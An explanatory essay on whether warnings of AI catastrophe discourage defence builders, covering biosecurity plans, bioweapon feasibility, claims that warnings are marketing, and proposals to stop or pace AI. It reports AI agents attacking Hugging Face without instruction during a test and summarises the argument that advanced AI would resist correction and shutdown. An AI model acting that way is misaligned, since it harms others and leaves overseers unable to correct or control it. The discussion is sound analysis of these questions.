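Five of the six items rely on AI, so a warning that frightened people away from AI in general would leave the defence builders Smith wants to recruit with fewer tools. This is the point on which he is closest to Huang. The first two items also restrict other people's work. Smith wants the United States and its AI companies to monitor the world's laboratories without relying on China, and it isn't obvious how they would monitor a laboratory in a country that refused.

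### The debate with Ramez Naam

Smith tested his arguments in a live online discussion with Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who foresaw the boom in solar power and batteries. According to Smith's account on Noahpinion, Naam listened to all his reasons for taking the threat more seriously but still believed that doomsday viruses are out of reach even for AI. When Smith turned to his preferred solutions, Naam took him more seriously and the two began to agree. Smith concludes that "people enjoy thinking about problems only once there are ideas for solutions".

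The lesson is plausible, but the evidence for it is one participant's interpretation of a single conversation. Smith posted a recording and a transcript, so anyone can check who said what, but Naam does not seem to have published his own account of whether or why he changed his mind. He may still have thought the danger remote and agreed only that clean indoor air is worth having. People who argue for an hour also tend to look for common ground towards the end.

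In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post on Smith's blog, Naam argued that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to keep itself going. He added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so. He is evidently a sceptic who puts numbers on his doubts and expects to revise them, so a lesson drawn from him may not apply to someone who finds the whole subject frightening.

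If Smith's account is right, it also counts against warnings that come without a remedy. Psychologists have run many experiments on messages that combine a threat with advice on what to do about it, and these are a better guide than one debate.

### Two plans that come with a warning

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity grants at the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argued in a 2025 podcast interview that defence against even the worst pathogens is cheaper and more feasible than pessimists assume. His argument rests on physical limits that apply to any germ, however cleverly designed. It has to reach a human body, and it can't pass through a good filter or survive enough heat, ultraviolet light or disinfectant. So he puts simple equipment first: reusable masks that keep for years in a warehouse, and ways to clean indoor air. In his plan, detection gives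 early notice, and the masks and clean air keep essential workers alive and working while scientists develop a medical treatment.

This answers a worry that Smith shares, that medicine would come too late. It also bears on fatalism. In the earlier example, a woman's decision about joining a project depended mostly on the share of the risk she thought it could remove. Snyder-Beattie describes a danger as bad as any Smith describes, but he tries to convince listeners that a larger share of it can be removed. The physics is the strongest part of his case. The logistics are much less certain, because somebody has to buy the masks years in advance, get them to the right people within days and persuade those people to wear them properly.

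The plan doesn't depend on Smith's odds, either. Take an invented chance of 1 in 1,000, over ten years, of an attack that kills 100 million people. That is 100,000 expected deaths. Preparations that removed a fifth of the risk would save 20,000 lives on average, and if they cost $20 billion the price would be $1 million a life, which is less than US regulators often accept for road or air safety. Snyder-Beattie is himself an example of someone who works on the problem without very high odds. *Exaggerating the risks* notes that many of the estimates he published earlier with Piers Millett were orders of magnitude below those of leading effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. (It finds little support for the lower estimates too.)

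Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed the other, broader plan in his essay "My techno-optimism", published in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that people die when it is delayed. But he thought that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and he proposed "d/acc", or defensive accelerationism. The "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic. Builders who follow it choose technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack or control them. His examples include better ventilation and earlier detection to fight disease, secure software, ways to check information, and infrastructure that can survive a disaster.

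Buterin's idea is a version of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. It gives engineers who have heard the warnings a way to keep building without shame, which may matter more for morale than any single item on his list. He did not rule out restraint, and in a January 2025 follow-up he considered an emergency power to cut the world's supply of computing for a year or two.

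It can be hard to decide which technologies count as defensive. An air filter clearly does. AI tools that design biological molecules are harder to classify, because the same kind of tool can help make a gene therapy or change what a virus does. Buterin's principle also leaves open who should pay. Smith and Coller want governments to pay, whereas Buterin distrusts concentrated power and would prefer not to depend on them.

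### Esvelt's appeal to biologists

Kevin Esvelt both builds technology and warns of catastrophe. He runs a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and 80,000 Hours describes him as best known for inventing a gene drive based on the editing tool CRISPR. A gene drive spreads an engineered trait through a wild species, and could one day stop mosquitoes from passing on malaria. He has also proposed ways to detect new pathogens and to screen every order of synthetic DNA.

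In a September 2026 appeal, much of which Noahpinion reproduces, Esvelt asked his colleagues not to "casually assert with confidence that nothing biological could bring down civilization". He agreed that most biological designs fail, but said an attacker with enough attempts needs only a few successes. He argued that vaccines would not reliably stop someone able to produce many different versions of a virus. Screening DNA orders might in principle do so, but he called the present defences "woefully inadequate".

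Esvelt said he had already learned from a language model about a kind of bioweapon he hadn't known was possible. The model had combined facts from separate specialities that perhaps no one person knew. Outsiders can't check this, since Esvelt would be reckless to publish the details, and an idea that surprises an expert may still fail in a laboratory. He himself said that AI "isn't there yet". He asked only that biologists stop giving assurances they can't support. If warnings can discourage people from building defences, so can an expert's assurance that there is no danger, because it can persuade funders that defences aren't needed.

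Esvelt was just as measured that month, after Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who had hidden their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. In a statement that Wain-Hobson quotes, he said none of it was evidence of an imminent attack. He worried about the combination of faster biology with medicines that depend on foreign raw materials, growing scepticism about vaccines and falling trust in health agencies. People could work on all those weaknesses without first settling how good AI will become at designing viruses.

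### How hard bioweapons are to make

Practitioners mainly object that the warnings skip the difficult part, because a design is harmless until someone with laboratory skills makes it. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) describes the amount of manual work as a barrier to any plan for a weapon, although a former official told the outlet that AI improves the odds for people with limited experience. The record so far supports the practitioners. According to Olvera, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed 5 people and injured 17, were the only bioterrorist attack since the 1980s to kill anyone. *How to solve AI biosecurity* notes that the main suspect was a veteran weapons researcher for the US Army, unlike the angry teenager Smith describes.

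Anthrax is a bacterium. Engineering a virus is a different task, and experts disagree widely about how many people could do it. Two specialists Olvera consulted estimated how many Americans have the means to misuse a virus's genome. One arrived at a figure that could run into the tens of thousands, the other at 40 to 70. Much of the gap came from how hard they thought one laboratory step was and whether they thought colleagues would notice someone working at night. A risk estimate based on this number could be wrong by a factor of several hundred, even before it accounts for any effect of AI.

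Claus Wilke, the virus designer who answered Smith, doubts that the design itself is possible. In the passages that Belshaw reproduces, he argues that viruses generally face a trade-off between spreading easily and killing often. Seasonal flu spreads well because it infects the upper airways, while the bird flu H5N1 infects the lower lungs, which makes it deadlier but less contagious. Wilke sees no reason to think AI could escape that trade-off without long and expensive experiments. He is "quite confident" that for at least a few decades nobody need worry about an attack that kills millions. He thinks Covid was close to the worst that a pandemic virus can be.

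Richard Moulange takes the opposite view of nature's limits. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that engineers have made materials much stronger than any natural one, so people could also make a disease worse than any natural one. The analogy supports Wilke about as much as it supports Moulange, because engineers needed a great deal of testing to make those materials. The two sides disagree about whether AI can learn enough from existing data to avoid most such testing. Smith thinks it may, since the published literature holds more than any person can read, but Wilke calls that belief a religion.

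The best-known evidence is a set of viruses that Stanford scientists designed with AI, and it is weaker than the headlines suggest. Sixteen of the hundreds of designs worked. Bioengineering researcher Jason Kaelber points out in War on the Rocks that every working design was at least 92% identical to a known virus, and that people had to do much of the work by hand. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026) compares this to training a model on many copies of a famous poem, giving it the first line and then praising it as a poet.

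If the doubters are right, alarm can misdirect effort. Kaelber says the important AI tools for designing viruses are specialised programs made with a fraction of the money behind Claude or GPT, so a slowdown at the big companies would probably do little for biological safety. He is equally critical of dismissive biologists, including Wilke, whose attitude he thinks encourages complacency. He worries that the fight between the two camps will draw attention away from people with practical proposals. Olvera adds that the people who know most about the risk seldom write in public, which leaves the subject to advocacy groups with an incentive to dwell on the worst case.

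But the doubters recommend many of the same defences as Smith. Wilke recommends surveillance for new pathogens, faster vaccine development, new antivirals and cleaner indoor air, along with routine vaccination and hand washing. Kaelber's priority is the ability to fight pandemics of known viruses, and he also favours screening DNA orders. They disagree with Smith about whether fear is a good reason to do these things, and about his more exotic proposals, such as hardening the body against organisms that don't exist. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental doom, similarly concludes that for AI in general, useful measures are more readily available and less sweeping than either side of the debate supposes.

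### Preparing before the danger is certain

Those who are alarmed can argue for building defences now without winning the argument about virology. Defences take years, so people have to start before the capability exists. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for a layered system before AI-enabled bioweapons become undeniable or, worse, somebody shows that they work. Wain-Hobson predicts that the few who saw the danger first would be accused of exaggerating, and that any academic consensus would come too late.

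The strength of this reply depends on when experts agree about the threat and when it arrives. If a defence takes ten years to build and society starts only when experts agree, two years before the threat arrives, people will be exposed for eight years. If Wilke is right that the danger is several decades away, society could wait ten years and still finish in time, probably with better and cheaper equipment. Stockpiles also expire, and detectors become obsolete. An early start therefore makes most sense for defences that pay for themselves in the meantime, such as clean air that also prevents flu. It is hardest to justify for a defence that works only against an organism nobody has made, so the accuracy of the warning matters a great deal in that case.

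Some people who want to act early would rather stop the dangerous work than build defences against it. eukaryote thinks the Stanford viruses were hardly new, but still asks scientists to give up this line of research "while we're ahead".

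## The cases that warnings sell AI and that they should slow it

Huang and Smith disagree about warnings, but both would consider it a loss if frightened engineers gave up. People who think warnings sell AI and people who want to slow AI down see no such loss at the companies that make frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### Warnings as advertising

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he wrote that his warning was not a marketing stunt. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who chairs the communication department at Boston College, answers that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement. He argues that AI companies need enormous sums, that investors will provide them only for an enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. Such a machine could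 presumably also do office tasks such as handling email. Serazio does not accuse Coxon of lying, but says the warning helps to sell AI, "intentional or not".

Serazio points out that researchers and executives called for a moratorium on more powerful AI in a March 2023 letter, and investors have put in hundreds of billions of dollars since. The letter evidently did not deter them, but that doesn't mean it attracted any investment. Serazio has also studied more than seventy commercials for AI, and they fit his argument badly. Their themes include entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, and the advertisers offer help with book clubs and children's fan letters. Companies apparently want AI to look harmless to customers, so if warnings of catastrophe help sell AI, they probably help sell it to investors.

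The same message can also lose a company support elsewhere. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, Kinzinger, a former US congressman, says that by forecasting that jobs would vanish, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told investors they must not miss the boom. But Kinzinger also blames such talk for much of the public anger at data centres, which AI companies need in order to spend the investors' money.

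The idea that criticism can work as publicity is older than the current alarm about AI. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, called it "criti-hype" in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021). He welcomed most of the new writing about technology's problems, but objected to critics who believe a company's boasts and change only the predicted outcome, from wonderful to terrible. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta's investors like to hear that the company can make people buy things as if by mind control, so a critic who warns of mind control repeats the company's sales pitch.

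Vinsel criticized outsiders who gain nothing from selling AI, whereas Serazio writes about people who may own shares. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, connects the two. He thinks the industry has promoted a myth of brilliant men with incomprehensible machines so successfully that it now believes the myth. If he is right, a warning can be sincere and still exist because of marketing.

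### Protection from rivals

The investor Steve Eisman, known for betting on the 2008 financial crisis, suspects a different commercial motive. He told CNBC that AI companies have no "moats", meaning nothing stops rivals from copying them, so "they're trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation". Asianet Newsable reports his comments and a similar charge from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who called the September warnings a "wave of PR".

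Regulation can protect a large company from smaller competitors because much of the cost of obeying a rule does not depend on the company's size. Suppose a set of safety tests costs $20 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of its revenue on them, but a start-up with $40 million would spend half. Economists call it regulatory capture when companies shape rules to their own advantage.

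David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, made the most specific version of the charge in December 2026. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, he said Anthropic's lobbyists wanted Congress to regulate any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The leading models take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. Sacks said a start-up that adapted a freely available model above the 10²⁵ limit would presumably inherit all the same duties. If he has the number right, the law would cover models well below the frontier. Such a detail can be better evidence of motive than a chief executive's tone, though it doesn't prove bad faith, since smaller models can be dangerous too.

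Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after Amodei published a plan on 30 November to slow AI with legal speed limits. The rise fits Eisman's theory, but investors may instead have been relieved that the limits were mild, and one morning's trading is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Alexander's rebuttal

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls all of these stories clearly false. He first argues that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. Three scientists shared computing's highest award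 in 2018 for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now campaign about AI's dangers. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

Some people have also risked losing money so that they could give a warning. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

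Alexander's second argument is about timing. Amodei was arguing for coordination nine years before his company had a lead that coordination could protect. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he took part in a long debate about how to keep superintelligence from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies let safety slide, and that he hoped they would cooperate. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives a coalition of laboratories that might one day work with an international body like NATO. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how they would raise more money and win.

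The blogger Zvi adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, mostly through social pressure, which would be odd if the companies thought such talk sold the product. They discourage it less when they have approved the statement, as in July, when more than a thousand employees signed a public letter about the pace of AI.

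Alexander's evidence makes it very hard to believe that the companies invented the fear. It is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that they repeat a sincere fear more loudly when doing so benefits them. Some of the people he cites are also self-selected, since employees who resign in protest are likely to be the most frightened. The survey figures depend on who answers and how the question is worded. Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* cites a December 2023 survey in which the median researcher gave extinction-level harm a 5% chance.

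People can also accept Amodei's sincerity and still oppose him. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant it, but observes that Anthropic is ahead in the race and about to sell shares to the public. He doesn't want the industry to police itself, however sincere Amodei may be.

For the risk of catastrophe, a warning's effect matters more than its motive. An honest, frightened founder may still attract an investor who hears only that the technology is powerful. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that talk of extinction increases investment in AI. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, but they think ChatGPT explains both the rise and the worry about extinction. Their paper is a philosophical analysis without a statistical test, and Uuk works for the Future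 of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter. Still, their explanation is simpler than Serazio's. Serazio and Huang also cannot both be right about the same investors.

### How fear helped to found the AI companies

The early history of the companies is a better test, because there the fear came before the boom.

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In a 2011 interview, while he was trying to build AI, he called it his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. Elon Musk, an early investor, told CNBC in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, which he thought could be dangerous, rather than to make a return.

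Altman's path to OpenAI was similar. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google had better do it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. The two men and their colleagues announced OpenAI in December 2015.

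Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has argued since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. In a February 2023 tweet, Altman said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work. According to Altman, Yudkowsky got many people interested in the subject, helped DeepMind find funding when few took it seriously, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing, since Yudkowsky wanted nothing of the kind, and The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* reports that Altman's Twitter profile once described him as a Yudkowsky "fan fiction account". But Altman was there when OpenAI began, so his account of that decision is first-hand.

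Amodei's account of Anthropic is more mixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he was a biologist who joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would speed up medicine, and that he saw the risks only later. Fear seems to have influenced what kind of company he wanted more than whether he would build AI. He hoped a careful company could start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff. When recruits join because of such a practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in it.

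If that is accurate, a reputation for taking catastrophe seriously has helped Anthropic hire people who make AI more powerful, though Amodei is describing his own company's success. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates cite safety to fit in.

Fear alone would not have led any of these people to build AI. They also had to believe that someone would build it anyway, and that they themselves would do it better. The first belief is a kind of fatalism, and it had the opposite effect on Altman from the one Pinker describes, because he despaired of stopping the technology and so went to work on it.

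It is much harder to say how much AI exists because of all this. The founders' own statements show that warnings of catastrophe were a reason for some of the most important capability builders to start. But a commenter under a post by Akash on the Effective Altruism Forum went too far in claiming that the AI safety community had created the race. The commenter argued that all the front-runners were safety companies and that ChatGPT had drawn billions into the field. Google and other firms were already investing in deep learning, and the largest sums came after a popular product, as Swoboda and colleagues point out.

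### The argument for stopping

Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the same fear in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of his institute. They argue that engineers cannot be sure what an AI system will pursue, because they train it rather than write its goals line by line. Whatever it pursues, it will do better if it stays switched on and controls more resources, so it has a reason to resist correction. If it were much more capable than people, it could foresee and defeat their attempts to stop it, and humanity would get no second try. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban superintelligence by treaty and enforce the ban by monitoring the advanced chips developers need.

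Bengio agrees with the first step, and writes that nobody knows how to make such a system behave as its developers intend. He is more open to the possibility of a solution and wants a massive effort to find one. He also accepts that slowing AI would delay its benefits, and says it may be worth finding the cure for cancer a bit later. In biodefence, the delayed benefits could include the AI tools in Smith's layered plan.

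The main disagreement is over whether careful work can make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on what builders do, and that the right choices can make it very small. Zvi complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on the much stronger claim that nobody using anything like present methods would succeed, which no experiment on today's weaker systems can settle.

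They aim to reduce building by having it banned. According to Zvi, the book persuaded Representative Greg Casar, who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a ban on superintelligence. In September, Soares went to Washington to meet one member of Congress, and about six came to ask questions.

### The argument for pacing

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) asks for less. He wants companies to slow capability building so that defence building can catch up.

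Two developments convinced him. AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could take over much of the internet.

He also says he did not want a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive or act on their own in any coherent way. Studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. It is useful to test any proposal to slow down by asking what people would do with the extra time, because delay makes them safer only if they use it.

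His plan has three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law hinders this. Governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first.

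In July, employees had asked for something even milder. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. It did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Fortune (2026) soon counted more than 1,200 names. The signatories were worried enough to want a way to slow AI, but they were still doing their jobs.

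Amodei accepts part of the claim that talk of doom does harm. In a January 2026 essay, quoted in Zvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". That is close to Pinker's worry about fatalism, which Huang accuses Amodei of spreading. Zvi thinks Amodei uses the point unfairly, to dismiss people who are more worried than he is.

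### Whether the careful would leave first

Both arguments for slowing down face the objection that warnings discourage the wrong people. An engineer who takes the danger seriously may resign, and one who thinks it is nonsense will take the job. Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already moving too fast. By contrast, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, used *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) to dispute the reasoning of critics who said their work would destroy the world.

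The same could happen to whole companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build the first superintelligence. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if the careful one builds it and 15% if the careless one does, so the overall risk is 10%. If the careful company quits because of warnings, the risk rises to 15%.

The result depends heavily on how much safer the careful company is. If its figure were 14%, the overall risk with both companies in the race would be 14.5%. Its departure might take some pressure off the other company, and if the slower pace cut that company's risk by a tenth, from 15% to 13.5%, the overall risk would be lower without the careful company. Zvi believes something like this. He considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate and says that by racing to the front it induces others to race as well. A resignation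 can also have effects beyond the loss of one worker, as Coxon's did when it brought Congress into the argument.

Those who want a slowdown mostly reply that nobody should have to quit the race alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company gains by going faster whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would prefer that both slow down. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, told people that they must coordinate to survive. A shared limit would bind careful and careless companies alike, so the careful ones would not give up their place.

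For that to work, each company must be able to see that the others are complying. One leading developer has said it would expect to slow or pause if its closest competitors verifiably did the same, according to Lawfare. Such a promise has no effect until someone can verify compliance, which is a large part of why Amodei wants the embedded evaluators.

Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back their products may look like a cartel. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out four arrangements: voluntary pauses under public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor whose failing grade would halt them all, and a legal duty to pause. The legal duty would avoid most of the cartel problem, but a government would have to be willing to impose it. Sacks was impatient with such obstacles in September. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that he told the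 leading companies to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier. He had a point, because a race with very few leaders is easier to slow than one with dozens, but those leaders would still worry about the companies behind them.

Musk endorsed Amodei's call but expected research to continue. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would make it harder for a would-be terrorist to use the newest model, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test.

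Coordination between countries is the hardest part of slowing AI. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back. Bengio says a treaty needs a common interest and a way to check compliance. He thinks the common interest exists, because the danger from an out-of-control AI system would cross borders. Checking compliance is difficult because software is easy to change and hide. He suggests building controls into advanced chips, which few companies can make, but warns that this would fail if someone found a way to train powerful AI with far less computing power.

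## Whether frightening messages make people give up or act

Both sides of the argument about morale have relied on polls, anecdotes and one blogger's account of a debate. Since the 1950s, psychologists have run experiments on the narrower question of how people respond to fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat. Most of these messages concern illness, smoking or dangerous driving, but a few recent trials have tested messages about a ruined climate or human extinction.

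### Threat first, then the remedy

In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described three ways people defend themselves against an alarming message. As *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises them, some people stop paying attention, some turn against the communicator and reject the argument, and others forget the message or play down the threat. Later psychologists proposed a "curvilinear" model, in which moderate fear persuades people better than mild fear, but strong fear makes them disengage.

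Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992, is one of the most widely used theories in the field. She argues that how people respond to a frightening message depends on two judgements, which they make in order.

People who receive a frightening message first judge the threat. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* divides this judgement into severity, or how bad the harm would be, and susceptibility, or how likely it is to happen to them. People who think the threat is trivial or unlikely ignore the message.

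People who do feel threatened then judge their efficacy, meaning whether an available action works and whether they can take it. A smoker may accept that quitting prevents cancer but doubt that he can quit. People who believe that an action works and that they can take it try to remove the danger, which Witte calls danger control. People who doubt either of these can't see how to remove the danger, so they try to get rid of the fear. This is fear control, and it includes denial, avoidance and what *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* calls reactance, or resistance to the message itself.

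Suppose a ventilation engineer hears that AI may soon help someone design a deadly airborne virus. If she believes the warning, and thinks that ultraviolet lamps would stop most infections in a school and that her firm could install them, the model predicts that she will get to work. If she believes the same warning but thinks the virus would spread despite the lamps, or that no school would pay for them, the model predicts that she will try to stop thinking about the subject.

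Noah Smith drew a similar lesson from his debate with Ramez Naam, and Steven Pinker describes a fatalist as someone who sees a large threat and no remedy. But fear control includes more than demoralisation. An AI engineer who reacts defensively to a warning, by deciding that it is nonsense, may go on building exactly as before.

### Evidence from health campaigns

The largest test of these theories is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people. The experiments date from 1962 to 2014, according to the University of Illinois's *There is something to fear* (2015).

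On average, a more frightening message moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards its recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations (95% interval 0.22 to 0.35), which is a modest effect. A randomly chosen person who received the more frightening message would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58% of the time, against 50% if the message had no effect. In the 71 samples where researchers also measured fear, the messages raised it by a full standard deviation, so researchers evidently had to increase fear a lot to produce this modest effect.

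The results varied widely, and chance explains only about 15% of the variation. Messages worked better when they stressed both that the harm was serious and that it could happen to the reader. In the 21 samples that allowed a proper comparison, Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for the curvilinear model, in which very frightening messages work less well than moderately frightening ones.

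Psychologists hold two versions of the theory about messages that describe a threat but say nothing about efficacy. In the strong version, such a message backfires, leaving people further from the recommended behaviour than a milder message would. In the weak version, it works less well but does not backfire. The data supported the weak version and not the strong one, which is the most important result for the argument about builders. Dolores Albarracín, one of the study's authors, said there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire.

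This is bad news for the idea that frightening people without offering a remedy usually makes them give up. It leaves room for the idea that it sometimes does, because a type of message can have a positive average even if particular experiments come out negative. Some experiments in the collection tested a frightening message both with and without a statement about efficacy:

- Wong and Cappella, with about 277 people in each comparison, found an effect of −0.01 without the statement and 0.81 with it.
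- Smerecnik and Ruiter, with 30 people in each, found −0.19 without it and 0.76 with it.
- Smalec and Klingle, with 22 people in each, found −0.60 without it and 1.40 with it.

The large apparent backfire in the last pair, −0.60, could easily be chance, because with only 22 people the margin of error is more than 0.8 either way. The first pair has a margin of about 0.24 and deserves much more weight. In that experiment, fear alone had roughly no effect, while fear with a remedy had a large one. An exception to this pattern is Wurtele and Maddux's experiment on persuading people to exercise, where the frightening message did best, at 1.42, without an efficacy statement.

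Peters, Ruiter and Kok found negative effects of fear appeals in a 2013 meta-analysis, and Kok and colleagues later claimed that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published comments on their paper, including one by White and Albarracín. Health organisations also disagree: the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

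The critics' case is strongest on behaviour, because it's easier to change what people say they intend to do than what they do. A later review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covered 54 articles, 42 of them published between 2020 and 2024. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that a frightening flipchart about tetanus made no difference. In at least one clear case, a frightening message had the wrong effect. *Misinformation lingers in memory* reports that when Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of sick children to encourage vaccination, the pictures strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. However, strengthening a false belief is different from causing despair.

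Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals worked better when they recommended something people do once, such as getting a vaccination, than something they must keep doing. Developing a vaccine takes years of repeated effort. If the result carries over to builders, a warning may be better at getting someone to apply for a job in biodefence than at keeping her there.

Albarracín cautioned that the studies compared people who saw more frightening material with people who saw less, and not necessarily frightened people with calm ones, according to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015). That is a weakness in a study of fear, but it suits this question quite well, because nobody expects warnings of catastrophe to stop and the practical choice is how frightening to make them. She also advised against relying on fear alone, and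 said that teaching people the skills they need would usually work better.

### A doom message in 63 countries

Health campaigns ask people to protect themselves, but one person's effort barely changes the outcome of a catastrophe, so it is harder to convince people that their actions will help. Climate change poses the same problem. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested a doom message about it on a very large scale in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*.

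The researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 12 groups. The control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*, and each of the other groups received one of 11 messages or exercises that experts had proposed. One message, written in what the researchers call a "doom and gloom" style, said that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought, and that anyone who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The researchers then measured four outcomes.

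| Measure | Doom message compared with control | Best result from any message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | No fall | 2.3% higher, from making the danger feel close |
| Support for climate policies | No fall on average, but lower among doubters | 2.6% higher, from writing to a child who will read the letter in 2055 |
| Willingness to share climate information online | 12.1% higher | The doom message |
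| Trees planted through a tedious task | Lower | No message beat the control |

For the last measure, participants could search pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. A real tree was planted for each page they finished, up to eight trees. They could stop at any time, and finished 5.2 pages on average.

The lower number of trees is the closest thing to demoralisation in any of these experiments. After reading frightening predictions, people were more willing to share a tip about eating less meat and dairy, which takes a moment, but did less of the tedious work that would help reduce the danger. If engineers reacted the same way, warnings would lead them to talk a lot about air filters but build fewer of them.

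Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that people may have felt that planting a few trees was futile against so large a problem. They also suggest that people may have had little patience left after several minutes on the survey, since the messages that reduced tree planting took the longest to complete. When the researchers adjusted for completion time, some of the negative effects remained, and five other messages now appeared to increase planting.

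Another result suggests that the effort of writing, rather than despair, reduced tree planting. Writing to a child in 2055 also reduced it, though participants described what they had done, and wanted to do, to leave the child a healthy planet. That seems unlikely to cause despair, but people who had just written 100 words may well have skipped a page of numbers.

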